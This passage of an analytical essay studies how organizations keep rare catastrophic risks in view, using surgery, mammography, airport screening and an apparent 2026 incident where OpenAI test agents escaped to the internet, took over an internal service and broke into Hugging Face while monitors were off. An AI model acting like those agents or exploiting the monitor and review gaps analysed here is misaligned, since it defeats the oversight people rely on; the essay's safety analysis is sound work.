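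Showing that a drill or a check prevents actual catastrophes is much harder. Suppose a harm occurs on a fraction *p* of occasions, and a practice halves that rate. By the usual formula, researchers need about 47/*p* occasions with the practice and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For the 1.5% death rate in the eight hospitals, that is about 3,100 patients in each group, fewer than Haynes and colleagues had. For a disaster that happens once in 100,000 occasions, it is 4.7 million occasions in each group. Organizations that guard against rare catastrophes will nearly always have to judge their practices by something more common, such as how people respond to a realistic simulation.

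### What the successful practices have in common

The clearest successes in surgery involve a specific action against a known hazard. The instruction "Give the antibiotic within 60 minutes before the incision" is specific, and doctors already knew that doing so prevents infections. An instruction to "consider the risks" might lead to a useful conversation, but people can also tick it off without doing anything. Approval prompts for AI agents are closer to the second kind, because a person has to recognize any dangerous command, often without guidance on what to look for.

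Feedback probably matters too. Staff can see immediately whether an oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, is working and whether a sponge count matches. The eight hospitals also learned where their care had fallen short before they introduced the checklist. In Ontario, public figures showed how often hospital staff reported using the checklist, but not whether they had used it well. That kind of feedback mainly encourages staff to record the checklist as complete.

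Practice for an emergency also needs to reproduce what makes the real event difficult. A team that may have to shut down a misbehaving AI system at night should practice with the people who would be on duty and the access they would have. It won't learn much from a meeting where everyone agrees that somebody would shut the system down.

AI companies could use surgical-style checklists for known hazards, such as a safety filter that isn't running, as happened with Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on its platforms for outside workers. Before any new platform opened, staff could send it a harmless test message designed to trigger the filter and confirm that an alert reached a reviewer. The test would take a few minutes and give a clear result each time. It wouldn't address dangers nobody had thought of, but it could catch a repeat of this failure.

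## What does the record of AI companies show so far?

Outsiders know the details of only a few safety failures at AI companies, including Anthropic's idle biological-weapons filters. The best documented failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents taking an internal test of hacking skills reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Dulled attention may partly explain their response to those signs, but missing monitors and poor communication explain at least as much.

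### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI gave its account on August 26 in a blog post titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The table, drawn mostly from the technical report, lists what staff saw and did.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The news did not reach the leaders of the July 5 response |
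| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | A crashed internal service that agents had taken over | Responders took it offline and fixed it, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
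| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders traced it to the test and began to stop the runs about five and a half hours later |

The agents were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know this until about a week later. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found evidence connecting the break-in to its agents, and the company disclosed this the next day.

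OpenAI admitted slightly more fault in its blog post than in its technical report. It wrote in the post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response," but in the report it wrote "could have." The June 27 alert appears in the technical report but not in the blog post's timeline.

### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding, but OpenAI says they "did not run" on the evaluations in this incident, so there were no monitor alerts for people to grow numb to.

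The activity was conspicuous. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, according to Forlini. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI was judging the system on an incident it had just spent weeks studying, and someone would still have had to act on the page.

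It's less clear why the monitors weren't running. OpenAI turns off some safeguards in these tests to see what a model can do without restrictions. But a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning doesn't restrict it, so the test didn't require leaving the monitor off. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding rather than on research. The computing power needed may also have been a factor, since the company says it is now putting significantly more into monitoring.

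Years of uneventful tests may also have made this kind of work look safe. If so, repetition affected people's judgment early on, when they decided where to put the monitors. OpenAI hasn't published how it made that decision.

### A break-in with no intruder

At least two groups at OpenAI knew about the message board before July, but the people leading the July 5 response did not. This is close to the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe.

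OpenAI says part of the problem was that the behavior was new, so it didn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents. Responders treated the July 5 incident much like a break-in. They worked out how the agents had taken over the service, blocked those routes and told the software's maker about the flaw. They apparently didn't ask why the agents kept trying to get around their restrictions, or what they might try next. OpenAI has since written clearer rules for when staff must escalate such behavior.

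NASA's engineers at first handled O-ring damage in a similar way, by finding a local cause, fixing it and flying again. But they knew about the earlier damage and had come to accept it. The people who led OpenAI's response seem not to have known about the earlier warnings, so they can hardly have grown used to them.

The three missed warnings are weak evidence of how often staff miss warnings. If each one had an even chance of leading someone to stop the tests for good, all three would still fail one time in eight, and outsiders would hear about that one time and rarely about the other seven. An even chance would be far too low for a hazard like this, but the incident can't show whether the real chance was higher or lower.

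### Why did the test continue on June 27?

Dulled attention is most plausible on June 27, because people looked into an alert and the test went on. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons for letting it continue.

The responders noticed the alert, so this wasn't habituation in its simplest form, but they may have investigated less thoroughly than they should have. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but OpenAI's account first mentions responders finding such access on July 5. June 27 was also a Saturday, when the people on call may have had few colleagues to consult.

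The closest thing to public evidence about attention inside OpenAI is a news story by Raphael Satter, quoted in the security blog post *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*. Four people familiar with the company's practices told Satter that it often runs several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees "sometimes struggle to keep up." That sounds more like overload than boredom. The account is also anonymous and describes the company in general, with no details about June 27.

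Staff may also have seen too many similar cases to be alarmed. OpenAI says that cheating by models is a long-standing problem and that it has patched the vast majority of cases it has observed. A responder who had seen hundreds of agents cheat could easily have treated this one as routine. That would be normalization of deviance, though only the responder could confirm it.

Or the decision may have been reasonable given what the responders knew. A test of hacking skills is supposed to produce hacking, so it probably sets off many alerts that need no action. The responders may also have believed that the agents couldn't reach the internet, although another team had seen them reach it a month earlier. If dangerous and harmless runs set off the same alert, even a fresh and careful person will let some dangerous ones continue.

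OpenAI's logs and messages could help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Habituation | The same responders spend less time on each alert as similar alerts pile up, and more after a break or a change in the alert's format |
| Overload | Decisions are quicker and worse on busy shifts, however long the responder has been in the job |
| Normalization of deviance | Written reasons refer to earlier cases that ended well, and behavior that once stopped a run no longer does |
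| Poor escalation | Someone reported the activity, and the report stopped with a person who could not act on it |
| An ambiguous alert | Experts who see the alert for the first time also let the run continue |

OpenAI could test the last explanation fairly cheaply. It could give outside security engineers the June 27 alert mixed in with ordinary ones, with the same information and time its own responders had. It would have to disguise the alert's details, because the incident is now famous. If most of the engineers stopped the run, the problem would lie with OpenAI's responders or their instructions. If hardly any did, the alert was probably too weak for anyone to act on.

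Interviews would be more useful for the sighting in late May. An investigator could ask what the team thought it had seen, whom it told and what it expected those people to do. Later events will have affected people's memories, so messages from the time would be better evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents and that Alabama's has issued a subpoena, so some of these messages may survive. The legal pressure may also make witnesses more guarded.

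The outside investigation doesn't resolve these questions. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, so their review left out the May sighting and the decisions of June 27 and July 5.

### Anthropic finds three incidents of its own

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced it was investigating three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. In the weeks after the attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

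The search that found these three incidents missed the fourth, from January, which staff came across only in August. The delay suggests that nobody was looking in the right place, and gives no sign that staff saw the incidents and ignored them. METR's later doubts about how well Anthropic monitors its models also fit this explanation.

Three companies had similar failures, so it is less likely that the main cause was something specific to OpenAI. Models may instead have become good enough at hacking to break out of test environments that had contained weaker models. If so, a clean record with the weaker models would have been a poor guide, even for people who paid full attention to it.

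However, competitors can share bad habits as well as technical problems. The disclosures also aren't independent, because OpenAI's announcement gave the other companies a strong reason to check their own records. Nobody knows what a similar search would have found a year earlier.

### The man who wrote the safety reports

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so few people are likely to know this safety ritual better. On October 3, 2026, he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned after three and a half years at the company.

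OpenAI releases its systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson describes this as trial and error, and argues that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He considers the Hugging Face attack typical of the industry, and thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care.

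Whether failures get worse overall depends on how fast a company learns. The expected harm from a release is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company learns enough from each generation of models to halve that chance, but the damage from a failure triples. Expected harm then grows by half with each generation and is about 7.6 times as high after five. If the damage grew by only half each time, expected harm would fall by a quarter per generation, and trial and error would be working. Robinson's argument depends on the first case being closer to the truth.

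Trial and error works only if each failure is small enough to recover from, and a company may not be able to tell in advance which failures will be. That is a stronger point than his claim that trial and error guarantees failures, because no other method rules them out. The nuclear and aviation industries also learned much of their caution from accidents.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes him calling for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning." Robinson doesn't think new regulations would be enough on their own, and he also wants a new science of controlling autonomous systems.

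This proposal is in tension with the worry that safety rituals dull attention, because nuclear plants and airports rely heavily on checklists, drills and inspections. A company that copied them would repeat many more small safety practices than it does now. Robinson objects to haste, which can lead a company to neglect a check even when nobody is bored with it. A monitor on the July evaluations would have been one of the redundant layers he has in mind.

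OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. That doesn't really answer Robinson, who objects to improving safeguards after each failure. Still, he is only one witness, and people who resign in protest aren't a random sample of staff.

### Did OpenAI close its Preparedness team?

In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its story.

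Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says the leaders in each area report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

For the problem exposed in July, this arrangement matters more than whether the team still exists. Different people at OpenAI each knew part of the warning, and nobody combined the parts in time. If specialists divide catastrophic risk by subject, they could overlook a danger that falls outside every subject, such as agents that cooperate across separate tests. But specialists who work inside other teams may hear about strange behavior sooner, and Jain might be able to connect what they report.

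Frequent reorganization could also leave fewer people who remember how a company handled past problems. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved safety teams in May 2024 and February 2026, and a third ended after its leader resigned in October 2024. Robinson wrote that he was among the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, so few of his colleagues could have remembered how OpenAI handled an oddity in 2022. Rapid hiring would also make most employees' tenures short, though, and none of this shows that the people in charge of catastrophic risk pay less attention to it.

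### Training on hold

OpenAI's response to the attack is the best evidence that its leaders still take large risks seriously. The company paused reinforcement learning, a major stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It also delayed the release of its Astra model, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI says this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research."

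OpenAI halted valuable work after an incident that injured nobody and did not affect its customers' data. NASA, by contrast, kept flying the shuttle while O-rings came back damaged, and BP kept restricting spending at Texas City after a $30 million fire. OpenAI also called its incident a "warning shot." Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people take fewer risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, so this description should encourage more caution than "our safeguards eventually worked" would have.

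But OpenAI paused training only after the attack had become public. The test continued after the private warning of June 27, and the tests stopped for about two days after July 5. A company can respond strongly to an obvious failure and still be bad at responding to less obvious ones, which is a serious weakness if the first obvious failure might be a catastrophe.

Public debate about the danger is also much livelier than it was at NASA or Boeing before their disasters. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, AI executives were demanding more details, and the company promised a technical report and a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, Fortune (2026) reported. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon seemed "spooked," according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and was later chief scientist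 of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News International.

These people still seem to be afraid, which makes it less likely that a long quiet period has lulled the whole industry. But many workers at Texas City were afraid too, and the gauge still wasn't repaired. A researcher who regularly argues about extinction can still miss a security alert that arrives on a weekend.

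### Nobody has measured vigilance over time

No published study appears to have measured whether staff at an AI company become more or less vigilant over months or years. Anthropic's approval-prompt study comes closest, but it tested hired outsiders in single sessions. Incident reports can't show how vigilance changes either, because they leave out the days without incidents.

The companies probably have some of the necessary data already. An alert system normally records when an alert arrived, when someone opened it and what they decided. At about 50 cases a week, a company would have roughly 2,600 human decisions after a year, enough to see whether reviewers spend less time on each case as the year goes on. But it couldn't tell from the logs whether reviewers also miss more real dangers, because hardly any of the cases would be dangerous.

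## How can a repeated check be built so that the rare danger is still noticed?

Changing what people look at has better evidence behind it than telling them to look harder, which mostly leads them to miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Some designs remove harmless items before a person sees them. Others add known dangers, which gives people practice and lets their employer measure how many they catch.

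### Filter first, then ask a person

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are dangerous. A filter catches 89% of the dangerous ones, as the classifier in Anthropic's August study did, and wrongly flags an assumed 1% of the harmless ones. It flags about nine dangerous actions and 100 harmless ones. If a reviewer sees only those 109 actions, about 8% of them are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of the original 10,000. The reviewer could spend about 15 minutes on each flagged action in the 28 hours it would take to spend ten seconds on each of the 10,000.

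These are large advantages, but they don't guarantee that people with a filter will do better than people without one. The table assumes that a flagged action goes ahead if the reviewer approves it.

| Who decides | Actions people read | Dangers stopped, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, catching 13.6% | 10,000 | 1.4 |
| Filter alone | 0 | 8.9 |
| Filter, then people who catch 13.6% of flagged dangers | 109 | 1.2 |
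| Filter, then people who catch 50% | 109 | 4.5 |
| Filter, then people who catch 90% | 109 | 8.0 |

If reviewers approve flagged dangers as readily as Anthropic's testers approved unflagged ones, adding the filter makes things slightly worse, because nobody sees the dangers it missed. Reviewers have to catch more than about 15% of the flagged dangers (13.6 divided by 89) for the filter and reviewers together to do better than people alone. Testers early in a session caught only about 17%. Reviewers who know that an action looked suspicious would probably do much better, although Anthropic's study didn't test this.

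A reviewer who can overrule the filter can never stop more dangers than the filter would alone. The reviewer helps by releasing harmless actions, about 100 of them here, which may be valuable if each block holds up somebody's work. For the worst actions, though, a company might prefer not to let anyone overrule the filter with a click. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, which is much harder to do by reflex.

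The filter in the example also lets through about one dangerous action among roughly 9,900 that nobody reads. About one in 9,000 of those unread actions is dangerous. Someone who read random samples of 100 would need about 90 samples to come across one dangerous action, and would still have to recognize it.

A filter's mistakes may also repeat. Suppose the same dangerous command comes up ten times. If people catch it 13.6% of the time, independently each time, they have a 77% chance of stopping it at least once. But a filter that doesn't recognize the command may let it through all ten times. Attackers can search for such gaps, so it makes sense to pay someone to search first. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the share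 of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

A company can also choose which actions people review based on how much damage each could do, rather than how suspicious it looks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who relies on the classifier for ordinary work but checks every step by hand when a session touches production systems. This gives him a chance to catch dangers the classifier would have let through.

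An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the rest to a person. If ten out of 10,000 actions were dangerous, that person would review 1,000 actions, and even if those included all ten dangerous ones, only 1% of the actions they reviewed would be dangerous. A filter has to be quite selective before it changes the reviewer's job much.

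### One radiologist instead of two

The best trial of a filter comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared this double reading with AI-supported reading in about 106,000 randomly assigned women. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

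The AI-supported radiologists found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under ordinary double reading. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the AI group also needed 44% fewer readings.

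Mammograms that the software scored highest were much more likely to show cancer than those it scored low. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues analyzed the first 80,000 women in the trial. Radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 mammograms with a score of 10, but in only about one of every 5,000 with scores from 1 to 7.

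Unlike in the agent example, a person still read every low-risk mammogram. Mammograms with scores from 1 to 7 accounted for about two-thirds of the AI group's readings but only six of its 244 detected cancers. Skipping them would have saved a great deal of work, but then nobody could have noticed if the software had started to score some kind of cancer as safe. These mammograms may also have contained more than six cancers, because radiologists are most likely to miss cancers when they are that rare.

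Hernström and colleagues say they showed radiologists the risk scores to reduce missed cancers when cancer was likely and false alarms when it was unlikely. In other words, they tried to use the prevalence effect. We can't tell from the trial how much the scores helped, because the software also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images.

The benefit didn't fade over the trial's 20 months. The AI group had 20% more detected cancers than the other group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and trusted it more over time, though chance could also explain the rise. All the readings took place at one center with one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

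### When reviewers defer to the filter

People can also trust a filter too much. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists 758 old mammograms, half of them from women who had cancer or developed it within two years, without telling them the proportion. The radiologists caught 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% when the same women were originally screened. But they also wanted to recall 33% of the healthy women, compared with 2% originally. Much of the gain evidently came from greater suspicion, which again had no consequences in a study with old images.

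At least six weeks later, the radiologists read the mammograms again, this time with an AI system's verdicts on the screen. Their false alarms fell to 14%, but they caught only 75% of the cancers. They found 16 cancers they had missed the first time but missed 39 they had caught before. They changed their minds most readily when the signs of cancer were subtle.

The AI system's threshold was part of the problem. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had kept a setting meant for ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, and it required too much evidence of cancer for a list where half the women had it. An AI company could make the same mistake by setting the threshold of a classifier's "low risk" label for ordinary traffic and then showing the label to people who review only flagged sessions.

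It may help to have people examine a case before they see the software's findings. In the Swedish trial, radiologists were told to read each mammogram before turning on the software's marks, though they could already see the overall risk score. A person reviewing agent actions could similarly record a first judgment before seeing the classifier's reasons. The company could then also track how often reviewers change a correct answer to a wrong one.

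### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports raise prevalence in the opposite way, by adding fake threats. With threat image projection, an X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the machine inserted one. If it did, the screener checks the bag again with the fake image removed.

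In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these seeded tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines added a fake threat to 2.9% of the images. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding one.

The researchers compared these scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the fakes also did better on the real items, with the odds of passing a covert test nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation in score. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes. An AI company whose reviewers catch 90% of seeded dangers should probably expect them to catch a smaller share of real ones.

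If almost every threat screeners see is fake, they may also take the message "no test image" to mean there is no threat. That message should worry them more than any other, because it means the machine didn't insert the suspicious object they just saw. Buser and colleagues therefore argue that airports should keep running covert tests with real objects as well.

### Eighty hits out of a hundred

Seeded tests let an organization estimate how many dangers its staff miss, which it can't do from ordinary records. Suppose a team catches 80 of 100 seeded dangers. Its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true rate probably lies between 72% and 88%. With only 25 seeds, the margin would be about 16 points, too wide to tell a good team from a mediocre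 one. Cutting the margin to 4 points would take about 400 seeds.

A company whose staff review 50 flagged sessions a week could add two seeded sessions each week and have 100 results after about a year. Adding ten a week would cut that to ten weeks but give the reviewers a fifth more work. The extra work seems reasonable if it shows whether the review works at all.

Comparing individual screeners takes more seeded tests. Buser and colleagues found that the airport needed between 93 and 189 tests per screener in each half-year to rank screeners with the minimum reliability that experts recommend. To reach the level experts prefer when a score affects someone's job, it would have needed between 357 and 728. The required number grew over time because the average score rose, which left less difference between screeners.

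A hit rate is also misleading without a false alarm rate, because a screener who stopped every bag would catch every fake threat. The airport's data weren't a reliable measure of how often screeners flagged harmless bags, since screeners also had to stop bags for ordinary rule violations such as large bottles of liquid. An AI company could avoid this problem by including sessions that it has already investigated and found harmless.

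### Seeds that look fake

When seeds look artificial, the employer gets an inflated score and the reviewer practices looking for a clue that a real danger won't have. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) shows a tray in which a laptop, a watch and a belt line up neatly while the projected bomb sits at an odd angle. Other projected bombs seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe.

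About one image in six had a visible alignment flaw. When 83 professional screeners looked at 600 of the projected threats, they spotted the badly aligned ones more easily. But the effect on the airport's overall figures was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without the flaws, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the fake threats instead of 11.7%. They recommend projecting threats onto moderately cluttered bags, where flaws are less common.

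Planted commands for AI agents could have a similar flaw, for example if one deletes a folder unrelated to the task. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. If some of those commands looked out of place, the testers might have missed an even larger share of commands that fit the session.

The same caution applies to simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails and counts who clicks. A falling click rate could mean that staff have become harder to fool or that they have learned to recognize the company's fakes. Buser and colleagues similarly could not tell how much of the rise in screeners' scores came from better skills and how much from seeing the same images again. To find out whether a test teaches anything, a company would have to train a random half of its staff and then send everyone new fakes written by someone else.

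### Practice with one danger may not help with another

Seeded tests seem to improve detection of the danger that people practice on. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for rare guns and knives without feedback. Partway through, the researchers inserted a short burst of images, half of which contained a weapon, and told people after each one whether they had been right. This made people miss fewer of the rare weapons. They became more willing to report a weapon, and this lasted into the next stretch of rare targets, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

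Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, replicated this with 102 students who looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in one burst or scattered among the others. Both methods improved detection of the rare Ts by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. Scattered tests may be more practical at work because they also show when a person's performance starts to slip.

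The researchers then asked students to look for either a T or an O, and in one version every seeded display contained the same letter. Students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students tended to look first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the seeded displays, which may explain why.

This limitation is serious for tail risks, because practice with common dangers might not help reviewers notice much rarer ones. The letters were deliberately very different from each other, and Becker and colleagues think practice with varied weapons might help people find weapons in general. Still, a company should probably plant many kinds of danger, including the ones it fears most, and report a separate detection rate for each, although it can't plant dangers nobody has thought of.

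In the final experiment, seeds helped even when students got no feedback on them. Detection of the commonly seeded letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9% across the groups with and without feedback. The main benefit apparently came from making the target seem less rare. Feedback is still worth including because it seemed to help most with the letter seeded less often.

Adding a second reader may help as much as inserting known test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. But with a second reader alone, the organization doesn't learn how many dangers both readers missed.

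Becker and colleagues describe two simpler remedies that didn't solve the problem in experiments: making people wait before they could answer, and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. A delay on approval prompts might therefore annoy developers without making them much more careful.

In a more promising experiment, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present, and the prevalence effect disappeared. But this method makes people pick something even when there is no danger, and the effect came back when they had to say whether the item they had picked was really a target. An AI company might still use the first step by having reviewers name the riskiest action in each session and sending those actions to a specialist, who would need a better way to judge them than looking again.

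Researchers have also reduced misses by giving people false feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a study in which people caught more rare targets after being told that some of their correct "nothing there" answers were misses. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit. At a company, false feedback would corrupt the records and probably destroy trust once staff found out. Seeded tests can make danger seem more common while giving people honest feedback about each answer.

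### Removing alarms that need no action

A hospital can raise prevalence without a separate filter by preventing useless alarms. Suppose a ward has 1,000 alarms and only ten need action, the same proportion that Bonafide and colleagues found on a children's ward. If loose sensors and overly tight limits cause 800 of the useless alarms, fixing the sensors and adjusting the limits would leave 200 alarms, of which 5% need action instead of 1%.

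A looser limit might also remove an important alarm. If the ward loses one of its ten important alarms, nurses who used to answer 80% of them in time would have to answer 89% of the other nine to answer as many in time as before. A hospital can check for this in advance by running recorded data through the new settings and seeing which important alarms disappear.

AI companies need to be especially careful about removing alerts based on their source. Silencing every alert from tests of hacking skills would have silenced OpenAI's June 27 alert. It would be safer to remove alerts about specific behavior that a test permits and keep any that suggest an agent has got outside the test.

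### Small penalties that arrive every time

A well-designed check achieves nothing if people skip it. A company could punish a few offenders severely or penalize every violation lightly. People can learn very different lessons from these two approaches, even when the average penalty is the same.

Suppose engineers sometimes skip a required safety test. Under one policy, the software refuses to release their work until they run it, which takes ten minutes every time. Under another, an auditor catches one violation in 100 and imposes a penalty equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes. On average, engineers lose ten minutes each time they try to skip the test under either policy. But under the second policy, about 61% of engineers who skip it 50 times will never have been caught, so in their own experience skipping carries no penalty.

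In the experiments on learning from experience, people came to discount rare losses, which supports the first policy. If employees do the same, a rare penalty will lose much of its deterrent effect even when everyone knows the odds. However, people may remember losing a job far longer than losing a few cents.

Severe penalties also discourage people from reporting problems, as happened with the safety cards on the Deepwater Horizon. People have little reason to hide a problem if the penalty is only a ten-minute delay.

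Frequent enforcement works only for violations that someone can detect easily and reliably. Software can check that an engineer ran a test, but it can't easily check whether the engineer thought about a surprising result. If a company enforces only the running of tests, it may get a perfect record of completed tests whose results nobody has read.

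## How can an organization keep catastrophic risk in view between disasters?

Even a well-designed check needs an organization to fund it, read the results and act on them. This is hardest in the quiet years after a disaster, when the people who remember it leave and other goals become more pressing. Much of the practical advice comes from researchers' descriptions of organizations that seem to manage it. The advice is often sensible, but researchers have tested little of it.

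### Organizations that expect a bad day

In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley studied three American organizations that ran great risks but rarely had serious accidents: the air traffic control system, an electricity company and the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. The group called them high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized how such organizations work in five principles. The best known is preoccupation with failure, which means treating small failures as possible signs of something larger and assuming one has missed something. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from the Finnish transport agency, gives the example of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, where staff remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail.

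Weick and Sutcliffe advised organizations to apply this principle by restating their goals as mistakes that must not occur, according to the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021), a review for the Australian mining industry. They wanted more than a system for reporting near misses, which is what many companies take the principle to require. An AI company could replace the goal "test our models thoroughly" with "never let an agent in a test reach the internet without someone finding out within ten minutes." Staff would then know what to look for and could tell when they had failed.

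The main weakness of this research is that the Berkeley group chose to study organizations that had succeeded. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 1% chance of disaster every year, whatever their habits. After ten years, about 904 will have had no disaster. A researcher who visited three of the 904 might well find impressive habits and credit them for the safe record. To learn whether the habits matter, the researcher would also have to look for them in the organizations that had disasters.

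The definition of a high-reliability organization makes the theory harder to test. Weick (2007) describes these organizations as having "fewer than their fair share of major incidents." An organization that worries constantly about failure but still has several disasters no longer qualifies, so it can't count as evidence against the theory. Hopkins (2014), in *Issues in safety science*, concluded that it is impossible to identify real examples with which to test or refine the theory.

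The original three organizations' success also has a rival explanation. All three were closely regulated and faced little market pressure, as the Sustainable Minerals Institute notes. AI companies are much less regulated and face much more market pressure, so copying the habits might not produce the same record.

Hospitals have since tried to adopt the principles, which allows some better tests of whether they work. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched 3,305 records and found only 11 suitable studies. In one, 32 children's hospitals trained staff in the principles, and serious safety events fell by 32% over three years. But that study followed the same hospitals over time, so other changes in those years may explain some of the fall.

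A stronger study compared 18 US Veterans Affairs facilities that adopted the principles with 121 that had not. Staff at the 18 reported more safety events and rated their workplaces higher for openness about errors. The number of serious safety events did not differ significantly between the groups. The extra reports could still be useful, but they are not evidence that patients were safer.

### How caution fades after an error

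The psychologist James Reason, whom Traficom quotes, thought constant unease was hard to sustain when the feared event had never happened, or had happened long ago to somebody else. Some evidence suggests that caution fades. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) develops a theory of how this happens from NASA's two shuttle disasters, then tests it on drug companies.

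UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as a withdrawal for safety reasons or a new boxed warning on a label. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The researchers blame the later decline in this extra caution on staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency after a long period without errors.

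This is better evidence than a case study, because the data also covered companies that had no serious error. But patents and trials are indirect measures of attention. A company that has just lost a drug may file fewer patents because it has less money. Some of the later decline may be reasonable, since a company that has fixed a problem has less reason to study it.

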